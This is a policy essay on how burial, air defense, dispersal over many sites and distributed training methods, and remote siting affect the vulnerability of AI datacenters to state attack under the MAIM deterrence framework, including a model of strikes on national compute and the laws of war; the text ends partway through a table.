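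### Testing the estimates of cost and delay

Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, says building in an underground bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as building above ground. He estimates that it takes over three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground (Jones 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*).

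Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt includes $12 billion for construction, land and utilities. If burial doubled that part, the total would rise by about a third, to $50 billion. Floor area gives another estimate of the premium. At Hall's price, 600,000 square meters would cost about $13 billion, half of which is the extra cost of being underground. Together, these estimates would put the premium between roughly $6 billion and $12 billion per gigawatt.

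This is much less than the MAIM paper implies, if its estimate is for a one-gigawatt site. For a site of that size to cost even $200 billion, construction would have to cost over 14 times the usual amount. A five-gigawatt project would cost about $250 billion, which is within the paper's range, but the same project would cost $190 billion above ground. The total seems prohibitive mainly because AI datacenters are expensive wherever they are built.

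Hall's figures deserve some suspicion because he sells bunkers, most of his clients want something smaller than a city block, and his price excludes power, cooling and servers. Costs could rise steeply at the scale of a large AI datacenter, which no known underground datacenter approaches. Even so, a government that believed its survival was at stake might pay several times this premium.

Delay is the stronger objection to burial. Large AI datacenters take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). If two years is typical, the MAIM paper's multiple implies six to ten years for a buried one. Hall's estimate is far shorter. Lefdal can install a new customer in about 12 months, but its mine already exists and its halls are only 10 to 15 megawatts. The MAIM paper's estimate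 therefore looks too high for a modest site in an old mine, but plausible for a new gigawatt-scale cavern.

Even a two-year delay would hurt a developer in a race. At the recent pace, the record for computing capacity at one site would grow about tenfold in that time, though growth may well slow. Hendrycks and Khoja still seem right that the main drawback of hardening is lost competitiveness, and a state that is only slightly ahead could lose its lead by burying its chips.

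### What air defenses can stop

Air defense avoids most of this delay, because an owner can keep building above ground while the military installs radars and interceptors nearby. How well it works depends mainly on the speed of the incoming weapon.

Slow drones are the easiest targets. The Iranian-designed Shahed and its Russian copies fly at roughly 180 kilometers per hour, so one takes almost seven minutes to cover the last 20 kilometers. Guns, jamming and small interceptor drones can all bring it down if someone detects it in time, and netting may stop it if it gets past them. Even so, Russia failed to stop the drones that hit Yandex.

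A ballistic missile arriving at two kilometers per second covers 20 kilometers in ten seconds. Its path is fairly predictable, but only a few systems, such as the American Patriot, can hit it, and each battery protects a limited area. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver, which makes it hard to calculate where an interceptor should meet them. Defenders have some chance of shooting them down but can't count on it. Ukraine says its Patriots have shot down Kinzhals, which Russia calls hypersonic, although the Kinzhal behaves more like a ballistic missile than the newest gliding weapons do.

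The Gulf war offers some evidence on missiles as well as drones. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Iran said in July it had struck two Amazon datacenters in Bahrain with missiles, and that satellite images showed damage to both. Bahrain hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, so the presence of American forces was evidently not enough to protect the sites.

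It is harder to learn how often defenses succeed. DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes. Governments at war have a strong incentive to exaggerate their interception rates, so investors who rely on those rates may be misled.

It is also unclear who would operate the defenses. A consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies told Vesti.ru for *ЦОДы под прицелом* that Russia had only just relaxed its ban on private use of such technology, and that private companies had no specialists to run it. A market for private defenses may be forming. The San Francisco startup Impact Drones is developing autonomous interceptors for datacenters, airports and power grids, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026).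 But a company is unlikely to field anything like a Patriot battery, so defense against missiles will depend on the state.

### How many attackers exhaust a defense?

Estimates published by 2025 put the cost of a Shahed-type drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and that of the newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, at about $4 million. Each interceptor fired at a drone would therefore cost 80 to 200 times as much as the drone, and crews often fire two.

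Interceptor drones reverse the cost ratio between defense and attack. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2026) reports that the United States has developed and tested several, including Bumblebee, Perseus and Merops. Reports in 2025 put the cost of a Merops interceptor at about $15,000, less than that of the drone it is meant to destroy. If such systems work as well as their makers hope, cheap drones may soon be a much smaller threat to a well-defended datacenter, though these interceptors offer no protection against ballistic missiles.

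The price ratio affects how long each side can keep fighting, but it is a poor guide to whether a datacenter is worth defending. A $4 million interceptor is a bargain if it prevents serious damage to a $38 billion site. A complete Patriot battery with its missiles is commonly estimated to cost about $1.1 billion, or 3% of the cost of a gigawatt site.

To see how a defense runs out, suppose a site has 100 interceptors and fires two at each incoming missile. It can engage 50 missiles, and the fifty-first meets no resistance. Suppose too that each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. If the two shots are independent, together they stop 96% of missiles:

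- 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96

If the defense has a 96% chance of stopping each missile, about two out of 50 would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 50 is only about 13% (0.96^50). These numbers are illustrative. Real defenses often do worse, because a decoy or a radar fault can make both shots at a missile fail.

If two missiles get through the air defenses, the damage depends on what they hit. Burial and air defense can complement each other, because rock protects the chips from the few weapons that get through, while interceptors protect the equipment on the surface. A site with both would be considerably harder to disable than a site with only one, but its owner would have to pay for both.

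The defender also has to choose what to protect. Giving each of the 99 sites that Epoch tracks its own Patriot battery would cost about $109 billion, and armies already want more batteries than manufacturers can deliver. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts datacenters with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October. A datacenter can't be moved when the threat rises, so its defenses have to be in place beforehand.

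### Threats that bypass both

Burial gives guards fewer entrances to watch, and Lefdal requires everyone underground to carry a tracking device. These measures help keep intruders out, but they don't help much against an authorized employee whom a foreign government has bribed or threatened.

Hackers can attack a buried datacenter without getting through the rock. Hendrycks and his co-authors add that rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Epoch AI notes that thousands of workers from many organizations pass through a large site, and that vetting them all is difficult. If burial does make construction three to five times longer, it gives saboteurs years more to act before the site provides any protection.

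Supply chains are exposed wherever the datacenter is. China produces over 70% of the world's transformer steel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and the United States has only two plants that can make the large transformers its most important sites need. A supplier could refuse to deliver, or deliver equipment that a hostile government had tampered with. A bunker can't function without replacement parts, and specialized cooling equipment might make it more dependent on a few suppliers than an ordinary site is.

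### The attacker's strength

Datacenter owners have mostly prepared for terrorists. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost told Jones that missile attacks had not been the top priority, and that the usual precautions, such as vehicle barriers and blast-proof windows, were meant to stop car bombs and smuggled explosives. Perimeter walls and protection for servers add only 5% to 7% to the cost, according to a company that sells blast-proof panels. These measures may be enough against a small group with explosives or a few drones, and burial would be excessive.

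Burial and air defense would make a large difference against a regional power such as Iran, which can send many drones and some ballistic missiles. An attacker with a limited stock of accurate missiles might get a few past the interceptors and damage some cooling units without destroying the chips. Keeping copies of the data elsewhere, which a computer scientist quoted by Jones calls the cheapest protection, would limit the harm further.

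A superpower has more missiles and better bombs than a smaller attacker. Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, too deep for Israel's conventional bombs to reach. In June 2025 American bombers dropped twelve 13.6-tonne bombs on the plant. Outside experts disagreed about the extent of the damage, but the plant's depth clearly gave Iran less assurance against American bombs than against Israeli ones.

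Fordow is an imperfect guide to a war between the United States and China, because Israel had already weakened Iran's air defenses and neither superpower could expect to fly heavy bombers over the other's territory so freely. A deep datacenter in Nevada or Sichuan might therefore survive a conventional attack better than Fordow did, but its surface equipment would be easier to destroy. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for long-range missiles, deployed to defend against a small North Korean attack, while China has hundreds of such missiles. China could overwhelm that defense if it were willing to use them, at an enormous risk of nuclear war.

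That risk probably protects an American or Chinese datacenter more than any amount of concrete could. It also gives a rival reason to apply pressure in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state could threaten assets unrelated to AI long before a buried datacenter opened, and protecting the datacenter would not protect those assets.

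## How much protection does spreading AI computing over many sites give?

Dispersal gives an attacker more sites to destroy, whereas burial and air defense make each site harder to destroy. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) urge governments to prioritize dispersal, and the UAE is already considering several sites instead of one campus. Whether dispersal protects AI development depends on how well the work runs across distant sites and how many of those sites the attacker can hit.

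### Why training has favored one site

Developers train a model by repeatedly running it on batches of data and adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior, after each batch. They speed this up with data parallelism, in which many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch. The groups then average their adjustments before starting the next batch. A large run can repeat this cycle more than a million times, and in the standard method every group waits for the slowest one.

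These exchanges need very high bandwidth. In Microsoft's Fairwater datacenters, each chip can exchange 1,800 gigabytes per second with the others in its rack, and the network between racks runs at 100 gigabytes per second. Distance also adds a delay that extra bandwidth can't remove. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through ordinary optical fiber, so a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km.

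In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues at Corning, which makes optical fiber, simulated how this delay affects training. Two datacenters with a total of 8,192 chips trained a model the size of GPT-3. Distances under 10 km barely slowed training, but at 1,000 km it took about 26 times as long on Nvidia's H100 chips. On the older A100, it took only about four times as long, because slower chips spend more time calculating and less time waiting. In a smaller simulation, doubling the bandwidth improved efficiency by less than 1%.

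They conclude that the best distance between two sites is 10 to 100 km. At that distance, a single blast would not hit both sites, but an attacker whose missiles can reach one can usually reach the other.

### Fast links between campuses

The 26-fold slowdown comes from a method that sends many separate messages and waits for the replies. Better software avoids most of this slowdown. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 across two datacenters about 1,000 km apart, with roughly 1,500 chips in each. The training ran at over 96% of its single-site speed, and the chips kept calculating while data traveled between the sites.

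Companies are now linking datacenters to train AI models across multiple sites. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for its AI network. It is linking sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any one facility, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). Google had already trained its first Gemini model in more than one datacenter, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

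Engineers are still fixing problems with these links. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues report in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) that training on tens of thousands of chips now spans several datacenters. Data arriving from far away can collide with local traffic, and the sender learns of the congestion too late to prevent losses. Temporarily storing the overflow at the destination shortened each training step by up to 14%.

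Chinese researchers are also working on training AI across multiple datacenters. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment on Huawei's Ascend hardware that split training into stages at different datacenters and cut the share of time chips sat idle by up to 79%.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a much larger case. It imagines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joined by 4,800 km of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites take about five seconds to process each batch. To keep the slowdown under 5%, they must exchange their results in a quarter of a second:

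- At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange involves about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million gigabits) of data. A 6-petabit-per-second link can send that in about 0.19 seconds.
- The signal's journey through the fiber adds about 0.024 seconds, for a total of roughly 0.22 seconds.

Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the datacenters. Epoch still expects companies to prefer single campuses until they can't find enough power, partly because some future training method might need more communication than long links allow.

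Spreading a run like this over many sites doesn't make it robust, because every site has to contribute to every update. If each of the 23 sites worked 99% of the time and failed independently, all of them would be working at once only about 79% of the time (0.99^23). The operator could drop a destroyed site and restart from a saved copy, so an attack on one site wouldn't necessarily end the run. But an attacker could cut the fiber instead, and nobody can guard 4,800 km of cable. Companies are designing these networks to find more electricity, and would have to design them differently to survive a war.

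### Training that synchronizes rarely

Methods that exchange data less often are more promising as protection. The best known is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing anything. If there are M sites, the average change since the last exchange is:

- Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ_old − θ_m)

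Here θ_old is the set of parameters all the sites started from, and θ_m is the set site m has reached. A second optimization step uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site continues from the result. Exchanging data once every 500 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 500.

The original DiLoCo method still made the sites wait for one another. In a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, a central synchronizer combines updates from whichever sites have sent them and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others continue training, and the failed site can rejoin later with an up-to-date copy of the model.

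*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with only 2 to 5 gigabits per second of long-distance bandwidth. Existing internet connections between datacenters can provide that, so an attacker could not stop such a run just by cutting a few dedicated cables. In simulations with eight datacenters, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained ones.

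Google also tested the method against hardware failures. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. With the chips divided into eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue.

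These failures were random and mostly brief, whereas a missile might destroy a whole site permanently. If six of eight equal sites were destroyed, the run could continue at about a quarter of its former speed, so 100 days of remaining work would take about 400. The synchronizer is another possible target, but it runs on ordinary processors, and the owner could presumably keep spares cheaply.

It is also unclear how much quality large models would lose. Google's models matched conventional ones in tests, but only at up to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from earlier DiLoCo results that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Extrapolating to 10,000 sites, it estimates that training would take six times as much computing as at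 one site.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports that a small model trained across three supercomputers predicted unseen text less well than one trained centrally. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the central model. Communication added only 6% to the running time, and the system lost no data on the four occasions when sites dropped out.

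A state could in theory spread training much further, over thousands of small machines. But as of the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier runs, and Epoch doubts that they will catch up this decade. For now, a state that wants to disperse frontier training can realistically only spread it over dozens of large datacenters, which are still visible from space.

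### Work that spreads more easily

Training is the hardest part of AI development to disperse. When a company runs a finished model for its users, each request can go to a different site, and the sites hardly need to communicate. Generating synthetic training data can be split among sites in the same way.

Reinforcement learning is nearly as easy to divide. The model attempts many problems, software scores its answers, and a training cluster uses the scores to improve the model. The attempts can take up most of the computing, and they can run anywhere, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. In one such run, the startup Prime Intellect spread the attempts over more than 800 machines or clusters, which together used four times as much computing as the machines doing the training.

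Large companies split this work too. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system that trains a model in one datacenter and generates its answers on chips in another. Each of those chips originally waited 7.8 seconds for the updated model. With better software, only the first pair waited, for 2.5 seconds.

This matters because MAIM's proponents most fear an intelligence recursion. Much of the work in a recursion would be running many automated researchers at once and testing their ideas in separate experiments, many of which could each fit at a single site. A dispersed network might therefore handle a recursion better than one giant training run. Some ideas would still need testing at full scale, so the largest sites would remain valuable targets.

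### How much would survive?

Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of destroying each site it targets. If all the computing is at one site, there is a 20% chance that all of it survives and an 80% chance that none does.

Now divide the same computing equally among ten sites, and suppose that the attacker strikes all of them. On average, 20% still survives. But the outcomes are very different:

- The chance that at least one site survives is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.
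- The chance that five or more survive is only about 3%.

Dispersal makes total loss unlikely, but most of the computing is also unlikely to survive a strong attack. A state that needed at least half its computing to continue would have a 20% chance of keeping it with one site, but only a 3% chance with ten. Ten sites do better against a weaker attack. If each site has a 30% chance of being destroyed, a single site survives 70% of the time, while at least half of ten sites survive 95% of the time. Air defense and dispersal can therefore support each other, although spreading the same interceptors over ten sites leaves fewer at each.

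The calculation changes again if the attacker can make only a fixed number of strikes. The table compares an attacker who strikes every site once with one who can make only five strikes in total.

| Number of equal sites | Average share surviving if every site is struck once | Average share surviving five strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% |
| 20 | 20% | 80% |
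| 50 | 20% | 92% |

Dispersal helps most against an attacker with few weapons. It helps less against a superpower, unless the number of sites grows faster than the number of strikes the superpower is willing to risk. It may reach that limit before it runs out of missiles, because a government might hope to pass off one act of sabotage as an accident but could hardly do so with 50 missile strikes.

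Real sites differ in size, which favors the attacker. The five largest of the 99 sites that Epoch tracks hold 28% of their combined power capacity, so five strikes on them would destroy about 22% of it on average. If all the sites were the same size, the figure would be 4%. But Epoch's list covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing, so the five largest sites probably hold around 13% of the total. A single company's most advanced work may well be more concentrated than that.

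These calculations also assume that the strikes succeed or fail independently. Malicious code or a regional blackout could disable several sites at once.

### A model of strikes on national computing

A 2026 model estimates how long strikes on a country's compute (the chips and running time available for AI) would delay its AI progress. It measures progress in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

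The model first sets the effective compute a country would need for a milestone, such as an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers or a superintelligence. It then projects how much computing the United States and China will have, using a forecast of global growth and Epoch's data on large clusters. China's share of the world's computing falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack. Next, the model estimates how much this computing speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Finally, it removes some of the computing and calculates how much later the country reaches the milestone.

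Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute has very little effect on the timeline, because each year's new chips provide more computing than the previous year's and soon make up for the loss. The maximum delay from one attack on the factories that make and package advanced chips is nearly ten times as long. But such an attack works best early, when the evidence that might justify it is weakest. By the time very capable systems exist, the country has installed most of the chips it needs.

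Attacking datacenters and chip factories together doesn't raise the maximum delay much, but the attack can come later and still be effective. In the most damaging scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of what the country adds each month. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than about three years. Across all the scenarios, the modeled delays range from roughly one to five years.

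To cause a delay of several years, an attacker would have to strike several dozen datacenters and chip factories. Some would need more than one hit, since a large campus has several halls and grid connections. China would have a harder task than the United States because it would have to destroy more sites with forces less able to operate far from home. It would also lose access to many of the Nvidia chips it relies on if it bombed the factories that make them.

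In the model, the government could almost cancel the delay from a combined attack on datacenters and factories by seizing 90% of the surviving compute and giving it to the leading AI company for research alone. After an attack on factories alone, the same pooling might even give the company more compute for research than if nobody had attacked.

An attack that destroys most of a country's compute could still leave the leading company with more compute for research than it had before. Suppose the company has 20% of the country's compute and, as in the model, spends 37% of that on serving customers. Its research then uses 12.6% of the national total. If an attack destroys 80% of the country's compute and the government gives the company 90% of the rest for research, its research gets 18% of the original total.

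A country can pool its compute only once, however. One that had already given its leading project most of its compute would have no such reserve, and a government worried enough about AI to expect an attack might well have done this. Pooling would also mean taking computing from hospitals, banks and other businesses during a crisis. The surviving chips would be scattered and of different types, so a large training run would depend on methods like Decoupled DiLoCo, which can already combine two generations of Google's chips.

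### Would the country keep building?

The model assumes that construction of new datacenters continues on its original schedule unless the attacker keeps striking, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, which would normally double every year, and an attack destroys 90 of them. The table shows what happens if construction continues as planned and if it shrinks in proportion to the surviving compute.

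| Years after the attack | Without an attack | Construction continues as planned | Construction shrinks with the surviving compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 40 |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 80 |

If construction continues, the country recovers its original 100 units within a year, and after three years it is about two months behind where it would have been. If construction shrinks by 90%, the country stays 3.3 years behind for as long as construction keeps growing at the same rate. If construction halves, the lag settles at about a year.

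It seems optimistic to assume that construction would continue as planned. As noted in the model's caveats, private investors and insurers would hesitate to fund a datacenter that a rival might bomb. A government could pay instead, but it would still have to wait for large transformers. Crews could also have trouble working under threat of another attack. Ukraine hit Sberbank's site at Balakovo before it was finished, and both Russia and Ukraine struck datacenters repeatedly.

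On the other hand, the model may overstate how much an attack destroys. Chips can survive a strike that shuts down their datacenter, as Yandex's supercomputers apparently did, and the owner could repair a damaged site faster than it could build a new one.

Another uncertain assumption is that AI research will increasingly accelerate itself. Algorithms would then keep improving after an attack, and each improvement would make the surviving chips more useful. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead models progress as dependent on growing amounts of compute for experiments. It measures progress by the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of this length. If this model is right, losing compute would hold a country back for longer.

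But if that view is right, software alone can't drive a sudden takeoff, and fear of such a takeoff is one of the main reasons a rival might consider attacking. The more AI research can speed itself up, the more a rival has to fear and the less time it gains by bombing datacenters late in the process.

### What growth already does to the threat

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argued that a country could rebuild destroyed datacenters or move training elsewhere, so MAIM lacked the near-certain effect of a nuclear attack. The strike model supports them on this point. If a country keeps building datacenters, a single round of strikes on them is a poor way to stop its AI program permanently, even if it never deliberately disperses them.

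An attacker also can't destroy what its rival has learned. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a state that breaks an AI agreement and copies its model and algorithmic insights out of its datacenters just before its rivals destroy them. The state could then start rebuilding with a decisive advantage. Copies of a model need far less protection than the chips that trained it and are much easier to hide.

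However, the threat of an attack can deter a country even if the attack would only delay its AI development. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, as MAIM's proponents believe, even a one-year delay might make a country lose the race. The threat would still deter, at least if the attacker expected its own datacenters to survive retaliation. Growth therefore weakens mutual vulnerability without ending it, and weakens it least when rivals are close in the race and the attacker can keep striking.

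Deliberate dispersal would add further protection, mainly by increasing the number of strikes needed to destroy a given share of compute. It would also make the remaining sites harder for a rival to count. But it would do little to protect the chip factories, which are so few and so slow to replace that attacking them early causes a much longer delay than bombing datacenters. A country that spread its chips over 100 sites but still bought them all from the same few factories would remain vulnerable for years.

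## Does siting datacenters far from cities protect them or expose them?

Remote siting protects people who would otherwise live near a datacenter, but unlike burial, air defense and dispersal, it does very little to protect the datacenter itself. It may even make an attack more likely, because a government might find it easier to order a strike that would kill fewer people.

A datacenter in a city is partly protected by the people around it, because anyone who bombs it has to accept that some of them may die. They are in effect hostages, even if the owner chose the site only for its power supply.

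### The case for avoiding cities

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building datacenters far from cities, which they call "city avoidance". They take the idea from the Cold War, when the superpowers put missile silos and command centers far from large populations. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over MAIM, gives similar advice to people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence. Delaney would also keep datacenters away from important military bases and public utilities, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

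In one respect, remote siting suits datacenters better than it suited missile silos. Nuclear strikes on silos would have spread fallout over cities downwind, but a conventional strike on a datacenter would not.

People who live near remote datacenters may see the siting as a danger to them. The silo fields of the Upper Midwest became known as a "nuclear sponge" because they would draw Soviet warheads away from cities and toward farmland (The Intercept, 2026). Rural communities that already object to a datacenter's water and electricity use could add the risk of attack to their complaints.

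Remote siting also does not protect the people at the site. A finished datacenter employs few workers for its size, but building a large one can take thousands. A rival that wanted to stop an AI project before it was running would have reason to strike during construction, while those workers were there.

### Is an easier attack a likelier one?

The wars of 2026 suggest that being in a city does little to protect a datacenter once fighting has begun. Russia damaged a datacenter in Kyiv, and Ukraine hit one in St. Petersburg. An attack also damaged an Oracle datacenter in Dubai about a month after Iran's first strikes on AWS, according to the Modern War Institute. But the drones used in most of these attacks carry fairly small warheads, so the attackers could expect few deaths outside the buildings. Civilian deaths would probably matter more to a government that was considering large missiles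 or was not yet at war.

An incident from June 2019 illustrates both sides of the argument. Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Donald Trump approved airstrikes in response, then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The expected deaths led him to cancel the strikes, and Iran avoided them partly because it had killed no one. However, a datacenter is worth hundreds of times as much as that drone, so its owner's government might be much more willing to retaliate.

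Whether remote siting saves lives overall depends on how the risk of a wider war changes with the number of people an attack kills. The expected deaths from one attack are:

- Deaths at and near the site + (chance of a wider war × deaths in that war)

Suppose a strike would kill 500 people at a city site or 20 at a remote one, and a wider war would kill a million. The last column of the table shows how much more likely an attack on the remote site would have to be for remote siting to cause more deaths than it prevents. The numbers are only illustrative.

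| Chance that the attack starts a wider war | Expected deaths, city site | Expected deaths, remote site | Remote siting costs lives if it multiplies the chance of attack by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in either case | 500 | 20 | 25 |
| 10% for the city, 5% for the remote site | 100,500 | 50,020 | 2 |
| 10% in both cases | 100,500 | 100,020 | 1.005 |

Remote siting is almost certainly worthwhile if there is no danger of a wider war. It is also worthwhile if a war is already under way and the enemy will attack regardless. If retaliation depends heavily on the number of dead, remote siting still helps unless it makes an attack much more tempting. But if any strike on the homeland is equally likely to start a war, however many people it kills, even a tiny increase in the chance of an attack outweighs the lives saved near the site.

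The United States and China may be closer to the last row than those who favor siting datacenters away from cities assume. Delaney argues that China could reasonably expect fierce retaliation for a strike on American soil. He adds that the victim might see an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power. Both problems would remain even if the datacenter were far from any city.

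MAIM's proponents can reply that a more believable threat makes attacks rarer. If a government knows that its rival is willing to strike an isolated campus, it may abandon the project that would provoke the strike. This works only if the government knows roughly what its rival will tolerate and cares more about avoiding an attack than about finishing the project. It also doesn't work when the attacker's aim is to hurt an enemy's economy, as it seems to have been for most of 2026, because the owner can't avoid that kind of attack by giving up an AI project.

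### What the laws of war require

A state that puts a military target in a city may be breaking international law. Article 58 of *Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to avoid locating military objectives within or near densely populated areas "to the maximum extent feasible". Queguiner (2006) explains that the duty is binding despite the words about feasibility, and that it applies in peacetime too, when a state decides where to build permanent facilities. He also considers the rule part of customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty, such as the United States, Israel and Iran. China is a party to the treaty.

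The rule covers only military objectives, and most datacenters are not military objectives most of the time. An object qualifies only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

Whether a datacenter is a military objective depends mainly on what it does now and what its owner intends it to do, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Processing intelligence or running military AI would count as military use. A contract between the owner and an army would not be enough, nor would having once trained a model that soldiers now use.

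Anthropic used 500,000 chips at an $11 billion Amazon datacenter in Indiana to help build Claude, which the US military reportedly used to speed up its strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept that the site could be a lawful target if it was still training the model for military operations when it was attacked, but that past training alone would not make it one.

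A datacenter that is training a future superintelligence fits these tests badly. Its owner's government might plan to use the result for weapons, but Just Security suggests that future military use would have to be almost certain, and the attacker's advantage can't be speculative. When in doubt, the attacker has to treat the site as civilian. Article 58 may therefore not apply to the sites that worry MAIM's proponents most until armed forces rely on them. In peacetime, the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force would also be a more basic obstacle to an attack.

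Once a war has begun, the law steers attackers toward remote sites. Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I* requires an attacker choosing between targets that offer a similar military advantage to pick the one whose destruction endangers civilians least. If datacenters in Memphis and rural Utah did equally valuable military work, an enemy that followed this rule and chose to attack one of them would have to choose the one in Utah.

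An owner can't lawfully place a datacenter in a city to shield it from attack, because the law prohibits using civilians as shields. If a government did so anyway, the datacenter would remain a lawful target, but the attacker would still have to take precautions for the people around it, as Queguiner points out.

Distance also fails to protect people who depend on a datacenter's services. Losing patient records harms a hospital just as much when the servers are 1,000 km away as when they are across the street. According to Just Security, an attacker should consider foreseeable deaths from such failures but can ignore inconvenience, such as disrupted online banking. Lawyers disagree about civilian servers in a building that is also used for military work. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as military, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that attackers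 must still count the damage to the civilian part.

Separating military computing from civilian computing might therefore spare more people than moving both to the countryside. South Korea built a dedicated datacenter for defense, so North Korea's 2017 cyberattack on it did not affect civilian services. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether the law already requires such separation.

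### Why datacenters are where they are

Companies are building datacenters in the countryside mostly for electricity and land. Developers plan to build 67% of new American datacenters in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, according to the Modern War Institute. One proposed campus in Utah would cover 40,000 acres (about 160 square kilometers) and have its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station.

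Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the obstacles to building datacenters in the United States. A grid connection can take years in some parts of the country, and permits and environmental reviews add delays. Residents object to the water use, the effect on power prices and the small number of jobs. Some counties have temporarily banned new datacenters, and several states are considering the same.

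Local opposition can push a datacenter project to a less populated area, but it also gives a rival a way to interfere without violence. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that a foreign government could use information campaigns to stir up existing anger at datacenters and at the power and water projects they need. Enough opposition could keep a datacenter from getting its permit.

Datacenters that answer users' questions benefit from being near those users, because distance adds delay, but training is much less tied to location. Commercial incentives therefore tend to move training, the work that rivals fear most, away from cities and keep everyday services closer to them. Colossus 2 is a big exception, because it is a training datacenter in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people.

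Since 2022, China's government has encouraged companies to build datacenters in the energy-rich north and west. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is a four-hour drive from Beijing. The region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in under two years, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). Xinhua's *N China's Hohhot drives green computing power with data center construction* (2026) reports that nearby Hohhot is connecting its Horinger datacenter cluster directly to wind and solar power.

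Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI datacenters at Horinger. Its computing hardware can draw about 170 megawatts, which should rise to 351 megawatts in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Using satellite images and public documents, Cottier and Bye (2026) found in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the site has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The images also show that builders demolished villages to make room. Few people now live right beside the datacenter, but Hohhot, with more than three million people, is just to the north.

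None of these choices looks like preparation for an attack, so a rival would learn very little from them about a government's intentions.

### Distance from people and distance from weapons

A site can be far from cities and still be close to an enemy. Sasovo, where Ukraine hit a Yandex datacenter, is a small town hundreds of kilometers from Moscow. A site beyond the Urals would have been safer because it is farther from Ukraine.

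| Site | People nearby | Distance from a likely attacker |
|---|---|---|
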